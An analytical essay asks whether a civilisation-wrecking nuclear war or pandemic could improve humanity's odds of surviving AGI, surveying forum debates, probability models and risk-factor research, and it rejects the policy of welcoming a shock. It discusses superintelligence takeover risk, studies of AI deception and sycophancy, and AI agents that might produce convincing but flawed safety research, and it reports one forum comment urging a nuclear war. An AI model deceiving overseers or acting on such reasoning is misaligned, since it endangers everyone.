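# Could a nuclear war or severe pandemic improve humanity's chances of surviving AGI?

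## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Several companies are trying to build both, and many researchers think the attempt could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Their main concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity want. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them, because they would be in the way of what it was trying to do.

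Most people who worry that humanity may not survive AGI look to better research or an agreed halt. A few have suggested that a shock, meaning a catastrophe short of extinction that halts or reverses economic progress worldwide, could also improve the odds. On this view, a nuclear war or severe pandemic on that scale would set back AI development along with the economy. The survivors would need decades to rebuild, so they would reach AGI later and perhaps better prepared. Humanity might then be more likely to survive, even though the shock had killed hundreds of millions or billions of people. The claim is about probabilities, and the deaths would be no less terrible if it were true.

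The idea is appealing only if AGI is near and alignment is far off, and many people now believe both. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026), Haggstrom points to a race between a few developers, mostly in northern California, and to AI capabilities that are already rising steeply. Many experts expect AI systems to start improving AI, which would speed up progress further. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has talked of building "a country of geniuses in a data center", perhaps within a couple of years, and Haggstrom does not find this entirely unrealistic. Haggstrom thinks alignment research lags far behind, and that nobody seems to have a convincing plan. He sees a real risk that humanity will be gone by the early 2030s, and complains that critics keep mistaking this for a prediction.

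### Three claims that people run together

The idea has three versions. The story claim is that if humanity survives AGI, a shock such as a nuclear war or severe pandemic will probably turn out to have been part of the story. The odds claim is that a shock would make survival more likely than it would otherwise have been. The policy claim is that people should welcome a shock or even bring one about.

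The story claim does not imply the odds claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shock before AGI is 80% likely, and that humanity survives AGI in 10% of futures with a shock and 20% of those without one. Out of 1,000 futures, 800 contain a shock, and humanity survives in 80 of them. The other 200 contain no shock, and humanity survives in 40. Two thirds of the futures in which humanity survives therefore contain a shock, even though a shock halves humanity's chance of survival.

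Conversely, a shock can greatly improve humanity's chance of survival and still appear in few of the futures where humanity survives. If a shock has a 2% chance of happening and raises the chance of survival from 10% to 30%, then 20 out of 1,000 futures contain a shock, and humanity survives in 6 of them. It also survives in 98 of the 980 futures without a shock. The shock therefore appears in about 6% of the futures where humanity survives.

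There is a narrower form of the story claim that does connect to the odds. Suppose shocks are more common among surviving futures than among futures in general. By Bayes' rule, that is true exactly when survival is more common with a shock than without one:

P(shock | survival) > P(shock) if and only if P(survival | shock) > P(survival | no shock)

Even so, this is only a correlation. A shock has more time to happen in futures where AGI arrives late, and a late arrival may itself improve humanity's chances of survival. Shocks could therefore be more common in futures where humanity survives, even if no shock helped.

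What makes the story claim tempting, I think it is fair to say of anyone who holds it, is extreme pessimism about everything else.

Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving AGI without an earlier shock, such as a nuclear war or severe pandemic, and a 1 in 20 chance with one. If the chance of a shock is 5%, then out of 100,000 futures, humanity survives in 250 with a shock and 95 without. Nearly three quarters of the futures where humanity survives include a shock, but those futures are only about a third of a percent of the total. If the chance of surviving without a shock is instead 1 in 10, the share that include a shock drops below 3%, and a shock halves the chance of survival. Much of the disagreement comes down to how likely humanity is to survive AGI without a catastrophe first.

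Getting from the odds claim to the policy claim requires different kinds of premises, about how to weigh the people a shock would kill against a change in the odds for everyone who might live later, how sure anyone could be of that change, and whether a deliberate slowdown would gain the same time without the deaths. One commenter on the 2021 post *What would we do if alignment were futile?* listed four beliefs: AGI is coming very fast, alignment work has basically no chance of succeeding in time, unaligned AGI means quick annihilation, and utilitarianism or consequentialism is right (roughly, only the results of an act count). Anyone who held all four, the commenter wrote, ought to be working to start a nuclear war. The fourth belief is a moral theory, which can't be derived from an estimate of survival odds. The person who replied disputed only the odds claim, objecting that a war "just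 delays the problem" and probably leaves civilisation in a worse position to solve alignment when the problem returns.

Press coverage has added to the confusion. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists, published an essay in *Time* calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with states prepared to use force to impose it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Vice's headline, *AI theorist says nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI*, presented this as a ranking of two disasters. Someone can think a war that leaves survivors is better than extinction and still reject all three claims. The essay proposed the halt as the way to save humanity and treated nuclear war as a possible consequence of enforcing it.

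### How large a shock

For this question, it matters how many years a catastrophe sets back technological progress, as well as how many people it kills.

A disruption of a few years is too small to improve humanity's chances of surviving AGI, because it would delay AGI a little and leave the rest of the situation unchanged. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and disrupted world trade, but OpenAI still released GPT-3, the ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in the middle of the pandemic's first year. The AI companies, the research community and the chip factories all survived.

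The claim is mainly about a catastrophe that sets civilization back by decades. The advanced economy stops working, the firms that build AI close or turn to more urgent things, and the survivors spend much of a lifetime regaining their earlier level of technology. Many people who remember the world before the catastrophe would live to see some of the rebuilt one. The claim may also cover a setback of a century or more, which is the size the philosopher William MacAskill has in mind in his model of repeated attempts at AGI. That would give more time, but the people who used it would never have known anyone now working on the problem. The claim does not cover extinction, which would prevent an AI catastrophe only by leaving no one to survive.

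These middle sizes are worth arguing about partly because extinction is hard to bring about. An essay from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, rates outright extinction as far less likely than a lesser global catastrophe for every risk its author knows of, except possibly advanced AI. The author also guesses that civilisation would be much more likely than not to recover, but calls the probability highly uncertain. A civilisation that never recovered would permanently lose most of its potential, which counts as an existential catastrophe even without AI. Anyone who claims that a shock improves humanity's chances has to subtract that risk from any gain.

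### Where the idea comes from

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked on the forum LessWrong whether a world with economic growth of 1% a year was more likely than one with 4% to build safe AI before dangerous AI. He guessed that it was, because he thought safety research depended more than work on dangerous AI on steps that had to be done one after another, which take calendar time. He would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. He also said, half-joking, that he should look for investments suited to an endless recession, since most of the futures in which anyone survived might be like that.

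Yudkowsky's post therefore made both a mild odds claim and a story claim, but about economic stagnation, not mass death. He also took care not to make the policy claim. He did not think trying to slow the world economy was an especially good use of anyone's effort, expected such attempts to have very little effect, and thought many of them were risky.

The mood was darker by 2021. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the edited transcript of a chat held that September, opens with his colleague Nate Soares putting the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and spoke of hoping for a miracle that his model of the world did not contain. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* responded by taking his model as true for the sake of argument. Its author, who has since disowned the piece, wanted far more money for alignment and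 roughly guessed that spending $2 billion a year instead of $100 million would fit 22 years of progress into 5. The piece also called for slowing AGI down through persuasion, export controls and public opinion, and for the United States to commit to acting against anyone who broke norms on AGI research, by means ranging from sanctions to war. The main text treated war as a way to enforce a halt and did not look to a catastrophe for rescue. The idea of starting a nuclear war to delay AGI came up only in the comments.

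The closest match to the exact claim is an option in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question Yudkowsky set up on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Traders bet on what the reason for the good outcome will be. In this option, the present civilisation crashes before powerful AGI, and the next one to rise is wiser and better run. In March 2026 traders put it at 2%. The favourite, at 17%, was that something simple works, such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being kind. Worldwide coordination to hold off AGI stood at 7%.

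The 2% is a probability given a good outcome, so it bears on the story claim and hardly at all on the odds claim. It covers two events together, the crash and the wiser successor. Yudkowsky warned on the page that splitting good outcomes into a long list tempts people to give the whole list too much probability. An outcome normally counts as "okay" only if the people now alive escape death and other awful fates, but he waived that condition to include this option.

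In *Manifold if okay AGI why*, the LessWrong discussion of the market, one commenter sorted the options by what would make AGI turn out well. She did not count a competent civilisation rising "from our ashes" as luck, but she could not credit it to the competence of any particular people either, because nobody can say who they would be. This fairly describes the gap in the option, which makes the crash easy enough to picture but doesn't explain how the later civilisation would survive AGI.

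Haggstrom's 2026 essay on how humanity might avoid an AI apocalypse illustrates how marginal the idea remains. He gives three main routes. A severe technical obstacle might make AI capabilities level off before AI can overpower humanity. Alignment might prove much easier than expected, or come about by default. Or people might stop the race and keep a moratorium in force, either indefinitely or until someone can show that going on is safe. He mentions a catastrophe unrelated to AI only as a possible fourth category, to show that the list is not complete. In that category, an ultra-lethal pandemic or some other disaster wipes out civilisation first, so humanity avoids the AI apocalypse but can hardly be said to survive.

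One of his mixed cases does resemble the claim, though. In it, a technical obstacle delays superintelligence until 2070, and alignment researchers use the intervening decades to solve a moderately difficult problem. Believers in the odds claim have roughly this case in mind, with a war in place of the technical obstacle. But a technical obstacle leaves the researchers alive, funded and able to work, and a war might not.

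No extended published defence of the claim seems to exist. It appears mostly in short remarks, in comment threads and that one betting option. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* is a full essay on a related question, how far a catastrophe would help or hurt compromise. It has a section on the "silver linings" of catastrophes, but it treats war as a key risk and social dislocation as a cause of further conflict. Anyone assessing the claim has to piece together the best case for it.

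### A war provoked by the AI race

The shock could also come from the AI race itself. Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence, and a rival believes that whoever builds it first will dominate for good. Fearing this, the rival starts a war while it still can, and the war turns nuclear. Smoke from burning cities then blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world (a nuclear winter), and the population falls below a billion.

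*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (owencb, 2024) warns that rapid AI development could upset the balance that now keeps nuclear powers at peace. One reason is that a state about to gain a decisive advantage cannot credibly promise never to use it (a commitment problem). Another is that each side has private information about its own strength that the other cannot check. Leaders may also decide badly under pressure.

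This scenario changes the comparison behind the odds claim. Without the war, frightened rivals would soon have rushed to build superintelligence, so humanity's chances of surviving were probably already poor, and a shock could more easily improve them. But the war also comes after researchers have done most of the work of building AGI. The next attempt could use whatever survives of that work, and the rivalry that started the war may survive too.

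## The case that a shock would raise the odds

The case for a shock starts from the belief that the present path very probably ends in an AI catastrophe. If humanity instead had a 90% chance of surviving AGI, a shock could raise that by at most ten percentage points, and wrecked institutions or a failed recovery could easily lower it by more.

Yudkowsky holds that belief about as firmly as anyone. "If we go ahead on this everyone will die," he wrote in his *Time* essay *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*. In a passage quoted in a comment on Soares's post *A note about differential technological development*, he says he would accept an AGI that did some decisive piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't think humanity is on course to get even that. If extinction is otherwise nearly certain, a war that killed billions of people but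 left survivors can look like the smaller disaster.

The risk must not only be high but also fall with time, or a shock would only put off the same outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence if safety research steadily reduces the danger. The longest waits come when research is fairly slow, because the danger then lasts for years but waiting still reduces it. When research is fast, a short delay is enough. When it is very slow, people gain little by waiting and go on dying of other causes in the meantime.

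Bostrom considers a peaceful delay and counts only the interests of people who already exist, so his waiting times don't apply to a nuclear war. But the case for a shock also requires alignment research to move at an intermediate pace, too slow to succeed in the years left before AGI but fast enough to succeed in the decades a shock would add.

### The serial-time argument

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave the main reason for thinking alignment is in that position. FAI stands for "friendly AI", his term at the time for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. He assumed that the long-term future depends on whether friendly or unfriendly AI comes first.

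He thought the most likely way to lose that race was to run out of serial time, the calendar time research takes when each step has to wait for the one before. He considered the hardest problem to be building an AI that could keep rewriting itself without changing its goals. Both that problem and the problem of giving the AI the right goals in the first place seemed to him to need mathematical insights that build on one another. He thought unfriendly AI was more like something many teams could cobble together in parallel, and he expected it to benefit more from raw computing power.

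Economic growth can fund more researchers and computers, but it can't add years, so a fast-growing world reaches any given level of technology after less time spent thinking. Yudkowsky suggested imagining that the world had reached its 2013 level of development ten years earlier, in 2003, and asking whether safety research would then be in a better or worse position. He called this a subtle question, but his argument implies that the position would be worse.

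Soares later illustrated the idea with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*, in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year problems.

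He expects such slow problems because he thinks technical fields have often been built on slightly wrong concepts. Those fields then advanced only when a new generation had learned the old framework thoroughly and was young enough to see past it. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, five years won't be enough, however many people join the field.

Soares was writing about research that speeds up AI, but in his model a shock would help only if it caused a long delay and people could use the extra time. Suppose AGI is five years away. A shock that adds 10 years leaves 15, which is still too few, so it kills a great many people and gains nothing. A shock that adds 30 years leaves 35, which is enough if people work on all four problems throughout. If nobody does any alignment research for the first 15 of those years, only 20 remain, which is too few.

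### Christiano's and Grace's replies

Paul Christiano, who later became a leading alignment researcher, commented on the 2013 post that the story was too specific to be likely. He broke it into five claims, said he did not see how anyone could give any of them more than a 50% chance, and put the chance of all five being true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

| Claim, as Christiano listed it | Yudkowsky's odds |
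|---|---|
| Whether AI is friendly matters more for the future than anything else | 5:1 or 10:1 in favour |
| AGI will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun | Not relevant to the argument |
| Safety depends mainly on a theory of how to keep an AI's goals stable | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour, taken together with the next claim |
| The main difficulty in finding that theory is its serial depth | (included above) |
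| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably affects how far AI work runs in parallel | 10:1 or better in favour |

Multiplying his odds gives a probability of roughly 50% to 66%, more than fifty times Christiano's. Yudkowsky also objected to the method, saying that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, and could have done so with the moon landing.

Christiano disagreed. He replied that most events that did happen really were unlikely beforehand, and that AI could turn out in many other ways. For example, there might be two approaches to AI, one safe and one dangerous, in which case more researchers could well help. He compared the argument to claiming that extra engineers make a dam less safe because one of them might find a way to build it before anyone understands it.

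Two of Christiano's doubts about slow growth apply less to a shock. Many more people now expect AGI soon. A 1% change in output might hardly affect AI research, but a collapse of the world economy certainly would. The remaining doubts are whether safety depends on a theory and whether that theory takes serial time. Yudkowsky called this the main weak point of his case, and said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

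In the same exchange, Christiano guessed that growth does far more good by reducing the risk of war than harm through AI research. He added that he knew Yudkowsky thought "a world war that killed nearly everyone might be positive rather than negative". Yudkowsky's reply neither accepted nor rejected this description of his view. He said he didn't find it obvious that somewhat slower growth leads to world wars, and that war seemed different from poverty in many respects. This limits how far his 2013 argument applies to war, because a stagnating country, unlike one devastated by war, still has its universities and researchers.

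Katja Grace, who later led the research group AI Impacts, accepted the other assumptions for the sake of argument but disputed the link between growth and parallel work. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, she wrote, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people. Growth saves time on everything else and leaves more for thinking, so it is more like slowing time down than speeding it up. She concluded that growth should help research that is hard to divide among people.

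Grace's objection is more serious for a shock than for a recession. Researchers who have to find food and fuel get less thinking done, so less alignment research might get done in the forty years after a nuclear war than in ten years of peace. A defender can answer that some of the benefit of waiting doesn't depend on productivity. Grace counts it as a loss when a novice replaces an experienced researcher, but Soares thinks this turnover is partly how a field gets rid of its bad ideas. If he is right, even a poor world could make some progress that wealth can't speed up, as long as somebody is still teaching the subject.

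### Does alignment research still gain from delay?

In 2013 there was nothing like a modern AI system to study, and Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of mathematics. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on large models, which need expensive hardware and improve with better models to examine. For example, a commenter on *A note about differential technological development* says researchers can mostly make sense of what large networks trained on photographs have learned, but not of what small networks trained on handwritten digits have learned. Without data centres, researchers could not run such experiments, even with plenty of time.

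AI systems also do some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI agents searched for training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods greatly reduced the failures while preserving most of the models' general ability. These methods also worked on a test held back from the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests and did worse, though they had to propose theirs in one go. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

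If most alignment work is like this, the serial-time argument is much weaker, because the work can be done in parallel, benefits from more computing power and may soon need few people. A shock would remove both the computers and the AI systems doing the research, and survivors would have to take over work that machines had begun to do better than people.

But the agents were working on failures that public benchmarks can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns the rest of the field, where important tasks are vague and people struggle to tell good work from bad. Even AI agents that were trying to help could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then go ahead, wrongly believing that the next system was safe. More computing power wouldn't obviously fix that, but more years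 might if people used them to find out what a correct answer looks like.

The other half of Yudkowsky's comparison, that work on dangerous AI is easy to divide up, has also become less certain. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that AI development has serial steps too. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million automated researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell does not compare safety research with the rest of AI research, and he says hardly anyone has studied how fast the limits on parallel work can rise. A commenter made a similar point in 2013, saying he was more confident that computer chips took serial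 time than that friendly AI did.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on safety research being more serial than capabilities research, because otherwise delay would give it no advantage. Whether it is more serial is still mostly a matter of judgement. One point in his favour is that a developer can see whether a model has become more capable but may not notice a subtle failure of alignment, so trial and error goes further in building AI than in making it safe.

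Some replies to Soares suggest that researchers might learn to align each generation of AI well enough to use it in aligning the next, without ever having a complete theory. One commenter calls this "alignment escape velocity". The defence of Soares's view is that many engineers can work in parallel only after someone has figured out how to approach the problem, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. A shock would interrupt the effort to align AI one generation at a time, so it could help only if that effort was going to fail.

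The timing of a delay also matters. In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Researchers could use that pause to study the system they were worried about. A nuclear war or severe pandemic would cause a delay at a time nobody chose, and researchers would probably have only their notes to work from.

The serial-time argument still holds for the conceptual part of alignment. If researchers still lack the basic ideas, those ideas take decades to develop, and a community of thinkers survives the disaster, the extra time could be worth more than the lost equipment. If researchers instead lack experience with powerful models, a shock would hinder alignment more than it would help.

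### Money, rivalry and time for something to change

Besides adding serial time, a shock might set back AI development more than alignment research. The largest training runs need enormous sums and a chip industry spread across several countries. If the world were struggling to produce enough food, that money would probably go elsewhere. Theoretical alignment work costs much less, so it might recover first and advance relative to AI capabilities, unless surviving chips let AI developers catch up quickly.

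A shock might also break up the race between companies and states. If most of the leading companies went bankrupt, or a rival power became too weak to compete, the remaining developers could stop and check their work without falling behind. But the pressure to race could just as well increase. One of the 2013 commenters, Kawoomba, pointed out that a cold war between China and the United States would slow economic growth but still speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed with Kawoomba's broader point, that research is such a small share of the world economy that almost any other effect can outweigh it. A government impoverished by the shock may still put AI near the top of its budget if it fears its neighbour.

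Slower growth could also leave more time for luck or better institutions to help. Wei Dai, another commenter, supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, researchers have done only 100 of the 2,000 units needed for friendly AI by then, so slower growth alone doesn't bring them closer. Wei Dai valued the extra 65 years because something might change the ratio between the two kinds of work in that time.

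Yudkowsky suggested that the change could come from the movement of people worried about such risks, which he said was growing faster than the economy and would catch up if given more years. The commenter owencb thought this was perhaps the strongest argument that growth was harmful, but said it depends on how much the movement's own growth relies on the economy. A recession might leave the movement nearly intact, but a nuclear war would kill many of its members and give the rest more urgent things to do. Survivors would also have decades to build better treaties and regulators, but they would start with damaged governments, and it is far from certain that disaster makes people more careful.

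A few people also hope for smarter humans. One commenter on Soares's post thinks that highly enhanced adults could exist in about 30 years and might be much better at alignment. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition to superintelligence. More money can't make children grow up faster, so this plan does need serial time. But it also needs advanced biology, which a shock would set back.

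### Why survivors might mostly live in stagnant worlds

Yudkowsky half-joked about investing for an endless recession, on the grounds that such scenarios "would account for a majority of surviving Everett branches". Everett branches are the parallel worlds in one interpretation of quantum mechanics. Money is useless in a future where everyone is dead, so an investor should care only about futures with survivors. If AI kills everyone in nearly all the prosperous futures, most of the futures with survivors will be stagnant.

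Other commenters took the joke further. RolfAndreassen suggested that recent recessions might be the reason anyone was still alive. gjm replied that the same reasoning "explained" two invented events, an earthquake that killed the founders of AI at their 1956 conference and a halt in computer chip improvements in the early 1980s. Someone who believes that only setbacks keep humanity alive can explain almost any setback this way, so such explanations are not evidence for the belief.

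Several people also complained about the mixing of ordinary uncertainty with quantum physics. The remark works without the physics. Suppose a shock before AGI has a 5% chance of happening, and that humanity's chance of surviving AGI is 2% without a shock and 20% with one. These are invented numbers, chosen to favour the claim. Out of 10,000 possible futures:

| | Futures | Humanity survives | Humanity does not survive |
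|---|---|---|---|
| Shock before AGI | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| No shock | 9,500 | 190 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 9,710 |

Shocks occur in only 5% of all futures but in 100 of the 290 surviving futures, or about 34%. Survivors would therefore be far more likely to have a shock in their past than anyone would have predicted beforehand. Yet even with a tenfold benefit, 400 of the 500 futures with a shock still end in failure. In those futures, the war or pandemic kills people, the survivors rebuild, and humanity is lost anyway.

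Most of the surviving futures don't include a shock either. With the other numbers unchanged, they would only if the chance of survival after a shock were above 38%. Stagnation could feature in most of them with a much smaller benefit, because it is more likely to happen. If it had a 30% chance of happening and raised the odds of survival only from 2% to 6%, it would feature in about 56% of the surviving futures. Yudkowsky's joke about a long recession can therefore hold if stagnation helps modestly, but a nuclear war or severe pandemic would have to help enormously.

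## The case that a shock would lower the odds

Someone can accept that alignment will take decades and that the present path is very dangerous, and still think a shock would make things worse. On this view, a shock would damage the conditions that make extra time useful. The survivors of a nuclear war or severe pandemic would be poor and frightened, and they would still face every danger other than AI while they rebuilt. By the time they could build AGI, they might do so in a hurry and for military use, with less safety research to draw on than today's developers have.

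### War as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord supplied the general idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. An existential risk factor, in his terms, is something that need not destroy humanity itself but raises the chance that something else will. He measures what a factor contributes by comparing two probabilities:

contribution = P(existential catastrophe, with the factor as it is now) − P(existential catastrophe, with the factor at its lowest)

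Ord's leading example is war between great powers. He puts total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guesses that roughly a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if people could be sure the great powers would not fight. He gives nuclear war only a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe, so on his figures war harms humanity's long-term prospects mostly through other dangers.

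An actual war would raise total risk by more than 1.7 points, because that figure already allows for the good chance that the great powers stay at peace. If the chance of war is one in three, and the whole difference comes from the wars that do break out, a war would raise total risk by about 5 points.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese argues that war makes agreements between countries and between AI labs much harder to reach, because they need a fairly peaceful political climate. A desperate population may also be more willing to gamble on a promising but possibly dangerous technology. McAleese's example is people suffering from severe climate change, but survivors of a nuclear war would have at least as much reason to gamble.

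People who think delay helps can reasonably reply that Ord's estimate covers great-power wars of every size, while the odds claim is about a shock large enough to cause both mistrust and delay. A war that left the chip factories standing would cause the mistrust without the delay. Ord also puts the risk from AI at only about 10% this century. Someone who puts it at 95% could agree that war makes every other danger worse and still expect total risk to fall, provided the delay cut the AI risk by enough. Ord's idea therefore gives a strong reason to expect harm from war in general, but it can't settle what a war that large would do. It also applies less to a pandemic, which may or may not turn countries against one another.

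### Fear as a reason to build

A country that expects an attack has a stronger reason than a secure country to build dangerous weapons, since falling behind could mean conquest. The same AI methods serve both civilian and military purposes. After a shock, few people would pay for chatbots, but armies would still want help with targeting, code-breaking and cyberattacks. The main customer for AI might then be a frightened government working in secret, which would make it hard for outside researchers to check what it was building.

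Kawoomba's point that a cold war can speed up military research has some historical support. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the forum user poppinfresh (2022) writes that the Cold War accelerated the development of rocketry and computers and increased nuclear stockpiles.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious wartime example. The United States began it in earnest in 1942, spent about $2 billion, employed well over 100,000 people at the peak and tested a bomb in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the early work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany would not have one, but hardly any of his colleagues followed him. The work continued even after Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

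The Soviet atomic bomb is a closer parallel. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, and a famine in 1946 and 1947 killed perhaps a million more. It still put a nuclear weapons programme near the top of its budget because it feared a rival, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. It saved a lot of time by copying an American design that its spies had obtained. A later AGI project might similarly copy whatever survives of today's AI research.

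I don't think the analogy extends much further. The Soviet state survived the war, along with a lot of heavy industry east of the fighting, and the United States and its farms were untouched, whereas a nuclear winter would damage harvests everywhere. A government also can't use prison labour to make advanced chips, as it can to mine uranium, because the chips depend on specialised firms in several countries. So for the first decades after a shock, a frightened government might want powerful AI but be unable to build it.

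That is also the best reply to the argument from insecurity. Fear speeds up research only when the research is possible, so it would matter most near the end of the recovery. By then the old enemies might have made peace. Within ten years of the end of the Second World War, West Germany and Japan were American allies. But the Soviet Union, an American ally during the war, had become an enemy, so a war can also lead to new rivalries.

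Another reply is that armies want weapons that obey them, so they have their own reason to fund work on controlling AI, and they might be stricter about testing than a company with a product to launch. I find this only partly reassuring. A commander who believes the enemy is six months ahead will accept a system he would otherwise reject, and he may learn little about how a superintelligence would behave from keeping an AI obedient in a simulated battle.

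### Other dangers while humanity waits

Delaying superintelligence carries risks even without an arms race. If an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from pandemics, wars and asteroids, every year without one is a year of exposure to them. But delay also allows more alignment research. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks it might remove, and tends to raise it if not.

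He uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and waiting does not by itself increase it. He relies on Ord for the sizes of the risks.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Type | Ord's estimate for a century |
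|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | State | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made causes | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made causes | Step | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | Step | 1 in 10 |

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about 1 percentage point. All the state risks together add about 0.003 percentage points a year. A year of delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and he concludes that humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

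The step risks in the table other than AI add up to about 8%, nearly as much as Ord's figure for AI. If superintelligence comes first and is aligned, it might help humanity survive the others, whereas if it comes last, humanity has to get through all of them without its help and then face AI as well. That is the best argument for hurrying, though hurrying also leaves less time for work on alignment.

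McAleese himself replies to this objection that if the world slowed work on all risky technologies together, the delay would add little exposure to new ones, which would remove most of its downside. He admits that the countries involved might never reach the necessary agreement. A shock wouldn't require one, since it would close biology labs along with data centres. This is probably the most useful point in his analysis for people who argue that a shock would improve the odds.

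But his gain of a point a year assumes that people are doing alignment research. On his straight line, a superintelligence built in 2032 carries a 40% risk and one built in 2062 carries 10%. If a shock caused that 30-year delay and slowed research to a tenth of its former pace, the risk would fall only to 37%. Those 3 points would have to outweigh any lasting damage from the shock, including the chance that civilisation never recovers. The other technologies might also return in a dangerous order. If dangerous biology needs less industry than advanced chips do, survivors could spend decades able to engineer a pandemic but not to build an AI that might help stop one.

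He acknowledges that the straight line is itself a guess. Progress might be quick at first and then slow to almost nothing, or it might depend on a single idea. An extreme pessimist also wouldn't give much weight to the benefits of an early aligned superintelligence, because they don't expect an early superintelligence to be aligned.

Research continues during a planned delay, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much that can matter. Gan models an AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building stronger models. Like McAleese, he finds that extra time helps only to the extent that safety research reduces the risk, and he stresses that nobody knows how productive that research is. In his scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the lab first puts all its computing power into safety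 research for some months, then develops at the usual pace, the chance falls to 8%, even if safety research is much less productive than the scenario's central estimate. The model's inputs are forecasters' judgements, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

A short delay helps so much in Gan's model because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits. It doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest to improve safety. A shock would reverse this, because survivors would have fewer computers each year for some time.

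A shock does have one advantage over a pause on this accounting. During a pause, existing AI systems stay in use, and the danger from them keeps adding up. A shock that shut down the data centres would remove most of that danger.

### Whether richer societies are safer

The harms of delay discussed so far come from particular dangers. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that poverty and slow growth are themselves dangerous, because people who are short of ordinary goods won't give up much of them for safety. He writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

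Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set out a version of the model. A society with technology level A could consume A, but it chooses to consume only a share x and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying to detect pandemics early. The chance of catastrophe per year, δ, is then

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and α and β are positive. Better technology raises the danger if x stays the same, and giving up consumption lowers it. The model also takes β to be larger than α, so a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all its further growth on safety can bring the danger down.

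At first people are poor enough that they value extra consumption more than extra safety, so they give up no consumption for safety, and the danger rises as technology advances. Later they have most of what they want and a more valuable future to protect, so they spend more on safety and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption drops fast enough as people get richer.

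Faster growth improves the odds of survival because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to care about safety. A shock has the opposite effects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than today's for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other hazards of the past century again. If such setbacks happened enough times, one of those hazards would presumably end in catastrophe.

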